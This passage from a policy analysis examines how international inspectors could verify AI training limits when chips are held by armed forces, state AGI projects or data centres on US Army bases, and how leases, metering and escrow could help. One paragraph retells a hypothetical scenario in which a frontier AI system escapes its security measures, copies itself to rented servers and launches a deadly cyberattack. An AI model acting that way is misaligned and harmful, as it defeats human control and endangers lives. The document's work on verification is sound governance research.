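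If military computing is exempt from inspection, a government could shield a commercial cluster by transferring it to its defence ministry. Secret military chips would also make civilian checks less reliable. Suppose a country has bought a million chips and inspectors find 900,000 of them. The government can say that the other 100,000 belong to the army, and inspectors cannot tell whether a company has hidden some. Those 100,000 chips could complete a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days.

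Full exemption would also do little to reassure a rival. Panda and McKeon observe that the greater the possible consequences of a technology, the harder it is for governments to rule out the worst case. A government that could not see what its rival's military clusters were doing would probably plan as if they were all training new models, and might expand its own clusters.

### A capped military allowance

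A cap on hidden military computing would give armed forces some privacy while letting rivals know the most that those forces could hide, as New START's limit on test bombers did. Panda and McKeon describe the IAEA's main task as the timely detection of any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. An AI cap would similarly allow an amount of hidden computing too small to matter.

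The training limit determines whether a country could keep enough chips closed to inspectors to help its military, but too few to reach the limit quickly. At a limit of 10^26 operations, a country could keep 7,900 H100-equivalents closed and still need a year to reach it. Those chips could run nearly 250 copies of a model, which would be useful to an army. At a limit of 10^24, the same one-year margin would allow only 79 chips, enough to run two copies.

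The cap would also have to shrink as algorithms improve. At the historical rate of progress, an allowance of 7,900 chips would fall to about 2,600 after a year and 880 after two. Defence ministries would resist this because they buy equipment for longer periods. The total allowance could be larger if the chips were divided into groups connected by slow links, which inspectors can check without seeing what the chips are computing. A group of 128 chips working alone would need about 62 years to reach 10^26 operations. It would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 in less than eight months, so slow links would not make a cap workable under that limit.

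Allies could pool their allowances as well. NATO's 32 members would together have about 250,000 closed chips under a cap of 7,900 each. An agreement could prevent this with a shared cap for each alliance, but the members would then have to divide it among themselves.

### Equal coverage with special procedures

The strongest argument for MIRI's approach is that a government gains little by moving chips onto a military base if the agreement covers every cluster. Covering every cluster is probably the only design that could work for a limit as low as 10^24 operations. New START's inspections of missile bases show that including military sites is possible in principle.

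The special procedures would have to be more definite than those in MIRI's draft. An agreement could require every site to allow a chip count, a power meter on the supply cable and an inspection of the links between groups of chips. A sensitive site could then withhold its users' requests, the model's answers and the purpose of the work. A country that refused the required checks could automatically lose part of its computing allowance. An accused country should have no vote on a challenge inspection.

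Under equal coverage, an intelligence agency would still have to tell a rival where its clusters are, which is a major concession. Coverage would also be weakest for further training of existing models, which is likely to be most of the training that armed forces do. A meter could reveal a large run, but 10^23 operations of further training, spread over months among ordinary work, would be much harder to recognise. To enforce a limit that low, inspectors would need to see some of the work itself, which a military host would most want to hide.

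For a limit around 10^26 operations, a combination looks more workable than any of the three designs alone. Inspectors would count chips and check links at every military and civilian site, but each country could have a capped number of chips whose work they did not examine. Governments unwilling to go that far could exempt military clusters but report how many chips those clusters contain, much as a state must report the total nuclear material it withdraws for a submarine. Rivals could not fully verify the number, but they could compare it with chip sales and the power supply of known bases.

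## Whether a government AI project would be harder to inspect

A government could close some military chips to inspectors, or it could go further and pool its country's frontier AI development in one state-led project. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build an atomic bomb. The programme would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. American frontier models still come from competing companies.

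Gathering a country's chips in a few places would help inspectors, whoever owned them. But putting the chips under a defence or intelligence agency would probably hinder inspectors more than it helped them, unless the agreement gave inspectors explicit rights at the agency's sites.

### Fewer sites and a single owner

Scher and Thiergart expect verification to become easier when a country concentrates its AI chips, because inspectors have fewer buildings to monitor. Ten visits a year could cover at most a quarter of 40 large sites, but if the country moved its chips to five sites, inspectors could visit each one twice.

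AI chips are easier to inspect when they are in fewer buildings, regardless of who owns or uses them. Cloud companies already rent out chips in one building to many customers. A government could therefore bring chips together without changing who owns them, for example by offering tax incentives to universities and small companies that move their chips into large data centres, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. If a state project replaced private companies but left its chips in 40 buildings, inspection would be no easier than before.

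The project would also have to replace the companies' clusters, not just add to them. If a country had two million chips and the project took 500,000, the other 1.5 million could still complete 15 training runs of 3 × 10^26 operations each in 90 days. Inspectors would still have to check the companies, as well as the project.

State ownership has some advantages for inspection. A government can usually admit inspectors to its own buildings without a warrant, and no company can object that they might pass its methods to a competitor. Defence ministries also have experience hosting inspectors, while few AI companies have anything comparable. American and Russian officers received each other's inspectors at missile bases for years, and international inspectors monitored the destruction of chemical weapons at American depots.

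A single project might also keep better control of its models. In a 2024 note, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, the research organisation Forethought expects one project to be more secure than several, other things being equal, because it would have fewer systems to defend and more government help. But it would also attract more serious attacks, and Forethought is unsure which effect would be larger. Good security would help inspectors if it kept the model weights in a few known places. Scher and Thiergart consider this a promising way to monitor how a model is used, because inspectors could concentrate on those places.

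### Secrecy in a state project

American classification rules do not normally cover a model that a company trains with its own money, but they would cover the same model if a government project built it. From the first day, officials could classify the weights, the training data and even the number of chips.

The Manhattan Project divided its work so that most workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know they were enriching uranium. If a government AI project did the same, few employees could recognise a false declaration to inspectors, and those few could face prosecution for pointing it out.

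Forethought, writing mainly about the concentration of power, argues that merging projects would also leave fewer outside experts with both the skill and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. This would make inspection harder too, because competing companies study one another's models and might notice if a rival's new model seemed too good for the computing it had declared. If a country had only one project, nearly everyone able to make that judgement might work there.

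Forethought also expects a single project to have closer ties to the government, partly because a President with limited time can follow one project more closely than several. A President who wanted to honour an inspection agreement could then enforce it with a single order, but could end access just as quickly. The project's founders could require safeguards, such as publishing its risk analyses. Forethought warns that these would be easier to reverse than competition between companies, because they would depend only on policy. Inspection rights in a project's charter would have the same weakness. A treaty would make those rights harder to withdraw, though Russia's conduct under New START shows that a treaty right can also fail.

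A government can also shut foreigners out of private AI. In June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models. But closing a commercial data centre to inspectors might worry foreign customers and investors, and a state project would have few of either to lose.

The reason for creating the project could matter as much as its legal form. Forethought points out that if a government merges its AI efforts to beat China, it may find it politically harder to slow down, even with a larger lead. Such a government would presumably also find it harder to admit Chinese inspectors. Forethought's best guess is that a merged Western project would intensify the race, because China would speed up and try harder to steal the models. It thinks merging is probably harmful overall, but stresses that it is very uncertain.

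### National projects that begin before an agreement

Scher and Thiergart describe a hypothetical future in which AI systems take over much of AI research in the late 2020s. The United States and China, seeing the economic and military stakes, merge their AI companies into national projects. One frontier system then escapes its security measures, copies itself to rented servers and carries out a cyberattack that causes hundreds of deaths. Other countries help delete every copy. The United States and China still fear that the other will race ahead, so they agree on measures to slow down, such as limiting new training runs, and need a way to verify them.

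The story is meant as a plausible scenario, not a forecast. If events happened in this order, both projects would have military work, secrecy rules and finished buildings before anyone negotiated access. Scher and Thiergart think that by then a project's code and weights might be as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons.

The disaster might also make both governments willing to allow more access, which can make up for immature technology. Inspectors could read the code running on the chips instead of waiting for a device that can check it without revealing it to them. To prevent leaks, they might live on site with limited contact with their home country, and a military base would have the housing and guards for this. Scher and Thiergart think that if AI is advancing quickly, the secrets inspectors learn might be out of date within months or a couple of years. Allowing this access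 would still be a much larger concession than New START required.

In the second story, an American company working with the government automates almost all remote work, and China threatens war if development continues. The two countries reach a mostly one-sided agreement, under which China checks that American development has slowed. The United States would have to open a partly governmental project to China without getting much access in return, whereas equal access helped make New START acceptable.

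### Data centres on Army land

The US Army is already inviting companies to build data centres on its bases. In March 2026 it conditionally selected the investment firm Carlyle for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas, and the data centre company CyrusOne for about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. According to the Army statement *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*, published by DVIDS, the companies would finance, build and operate the centres. The Army projected initial operations at Fort Bliss in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, and at Dugway in fiscal 2029. Both companies still had to negotiate their leases.

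On 19 November 2026 the Army asked for proposals at nine other bases, including Fort Bragg in North Carolina, Fort Hood in Texas and Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky. This time it mainly wants power plants. It prefers proposals that add a data centre, but will not consider a data centre alone. The deadline is 18 January 2027, according to *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026), so the Army has not yet chosen any developers. The winners would sign a binding term sheet and then a lease, according to *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight.

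The Army would be the landlord under these leases. National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026) says that developers must find their own financing and customers, and that the Army does not commit to buying any power or computing. The earlier projects may involve more military use, since TechRadar's *US Army will host commercial data centers on 'underutilized' base land* reports that the Army would get access to computing power in return for the land.

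Companies have reasons other than secrecy to build data centres on military bases. Cook cites an August poll in which about three in five American adults opposed new data centres in their area. Building on a base may spare a developer some local planning restrictions, as National Law Review notes, though the Army still asks developers how they would deal with local opposition. Commercial AI could therefore move onto military bases even if no government was trying to hide it.

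The Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories and builds nuclear weapons, has made a similar offer. In July 2025 it chose four sites for private AI data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Nuclear weapons work takes place at Oak Ridge and Savannah River, so an AI inspector there could face some of the same problems as on an Army base.

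China has steered new data centres towards eight national computing hubs since 2022. Outsiders can learn little from this civilian plan about computing in the Chinese armed forces. The US Army publishes the names of its bases and the terms of its offers, so Chinese inspectors would probably start with much more public information than American inspectors would.

### A commercial tenant or a military programme

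Private chips do not become part of a military AI programme just because they sit on military land under a commercial lease. In a military programme, an armed force or intelligence agency would own or reserve the chips, choose what they run and keep the resulting models. An agreement should treat the two differently, but a government could use the fact that both are on military land to obscure the difference.

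Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips on a base and rents 5,000 of them to the Army. Wording like the EU AI Act's would exempt only the work on those 5,000 chips. The United States' exclusion from nuclear inspections extends to places associated with security activities, so with similar wording the government could try to close all 100,000 chips to inspectors.

The Army's plans would help it make that argument. According to National Law Review, the Army's first preference for any data centre at the nine bases is a secure facility that can support classified work, and its second is a large AI facility. A tenant might therefore build to classified standards before it had any classified customers. Holland & Knight quotes the Army office in charge as calling the projects "Super Intelligence infrastructure", and the Army Secretary described AI as "a strategic asset" when announcing the first two.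 An agreement should base any exemption on what the chips are used for, since a building's security standard or an official's description could otherwise exempt ordinary commercial work.

A data centre on a military base would be harder to inspect even if the tenant has no military customers. Inspectors would have to pass through military security, and might see troops or equipment on the way. Dugway tests defences against chemical and biological weapons, and the Army would not want a rival's specialists to observe that work. Fort Bragg is home to airborne and special operations forces that can deploy at short notice. If an AI agreement copied New START's clause on temporary exemptions, the United States could close Fort Bragg to inspectors during an operation, and so keep them out of an unrelated data centre there.

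Scher and Thiergart advise against placing AI data centres in sensitive military facilities because the greater risk of leaking secrets could make physical inspections and chip tracking much more difficult. They work for MIRI but give this as their own view. They think keeping the data centres separate from these facilities is highly feasible and could take one to two years.

Their advice is sound for new sites, but it does not show that a data centre on a base cannot be inspected. Fort Bliss covers more than a million acres, so Carlyle's plot would take up just over 0.1 per cent of it. If the plot were at the edge and had its own gate, inspectors might never need to enter the rest of the base. Two of the nine bases on the November list, Blue Grass Army Depot and Pine Bluff Arsenal, hosted international inspectors while the United States destroyed chemical weapons there.

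### Four ways to organise military AI

The table compares four arrangements. The judgements assume that no special treaty rules apply and that inspectors are checking a limit on large training runs.

| Arrangement | Legal exemption | Physical access | Shared secrets | Ease of suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with a classified copy of its model | Likely for the copy, weak for the training site | Good at the training site, unlikely at the copy's site | Few at the training site | Difficult to justify at the training site |
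| Cleared company campus | Likely for classified halls, arguable for shared equipment | Good if classified work has its own hall, poor if jobs mix | Some staff, power and networks | Easier, because the state can cite the classified work |
| Civilian government laboratory | Weak, unless it also does weapons work | Good if the government agrees | Depends on who else uses the machines | Easy to order, harder to justify on military grounds |
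| Defence or intelligence programme | Strong | Poor without a treaty right | Almost everything | Easy to order and to justify |

Inspectors have the best default position when a company has a classified copy. Their position can be nearly as good at a cleared campus if the company keeps its classified work separate.

A civilian laboratory could be even easier to inspect than a company if its government wanted to cooperate. It would have one public owner and no commercial rivals to guard against, and many laboratories have long experience with foreign scientists. But a laboratory described as civilian may also do military work. The Energy Department's laboratories include Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design nuclear weapons. If weapons scientists and AI researchers used the same cluster, the laboratory would have many of the access problems of a defence programme.

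Inspectors' access to a defence or intelligence programme depends most on the text of the agreement. If the text doesn't address access, the government can plausibly claim an exemption, control who enters the site and cite security for any refusal. But an explicit right of access, like the one in New START for missile bases, could make such a programme easier to inspect than a company campus where nobody can say which chips do classified work.

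A government could also start a project in a civilian laboratory and transfer it to the defence ministry later. An agreement could keep the site open to inspection by requiring inspections of every computing cluster above a certain size, whoever owned it.

### Building for inspection

Putting AI chips in their own buildings would help inspectors most. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping the chips apart from both other computing and sensitive military sites. If AI chips share a building with other computers, a power meter on the building cannot show which machines are doing what, and an emergency shutdown of the chips could cut off unrelated services.

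At the Army's nine bases, developers must be able to supply the host base within an hour of a grid failure and for at least 14 days, so one power plant may serve both the base and the data centre. The Army also wants any data centre to draw no more than 1.15 watts in total for each watt its computers use. A data centre that met this target and drew 100 megawatts at full load would hold between about 68,000 and 78,000 chips if it used Nvidia's DGX H100 servers. But if the base drew another 20 megawatts through the same meter, an inspector could not distinguish that load from almost 16,000 more chips. A separate meter for the data centre would solve this without revealing how much power the base uses.

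Monitoring equipment is easiest to install during construction. Inspectors could check the cable routes before workers closed the walls, and fit meters and cameras before any secret data arrived. Adding them later to a working classified data hall might mean stopping its computing jobs and getting security clearances for the installers. A host would reasonably worry that inspectors might plant listening devices. In the 1980s the United States found that Soviet builders had built such devices into the structure of its new embassy in Moscow. The host could reduce this risk by installing the equipment itself while inspectors watched, using equipment that both sides had tested.

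Leases could also provide for inspection. The Army proposes an initial term of 25 years, so a lease signed in 2027 would run until 2052. The law normally limits such leases to five years and lets the military revoke them at will, but the Army Secretary may allow a longer term and waive the right to revoke. If the Army waived that right and the lease did not mention inspection, the tenant could object when a later agreement required it. A short clause could require the tenant to admit inspectors under any future treaty and to keep commercial and classified chips apart.

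A national project could also start keeping records before any agreement existed. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of cryptographic escrow in which a government hands over an encrypted account of its activities and later reveals selected parts. The other side would notice if the government changed the account afterwards. A project could deposit a record of its chips and training runs every month, then open the relevant entries once there was an agreement. This would not prove that the original entries were true, but a government that lied would have to do so before it knew which entries inspectors would check.

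Finally, a government could restrict the project to pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Companies would adapt the pre-trained models for customers, and the armed forces would adapt their own copies on classified networks. The pre-training site would hold no military requests or intelligence reports, so the government would have much less reason to keep inspectors out. A defence ministry might dislike depending on a site that foreigners could inspect, but it already depends on commercial data centres for the models it uses.
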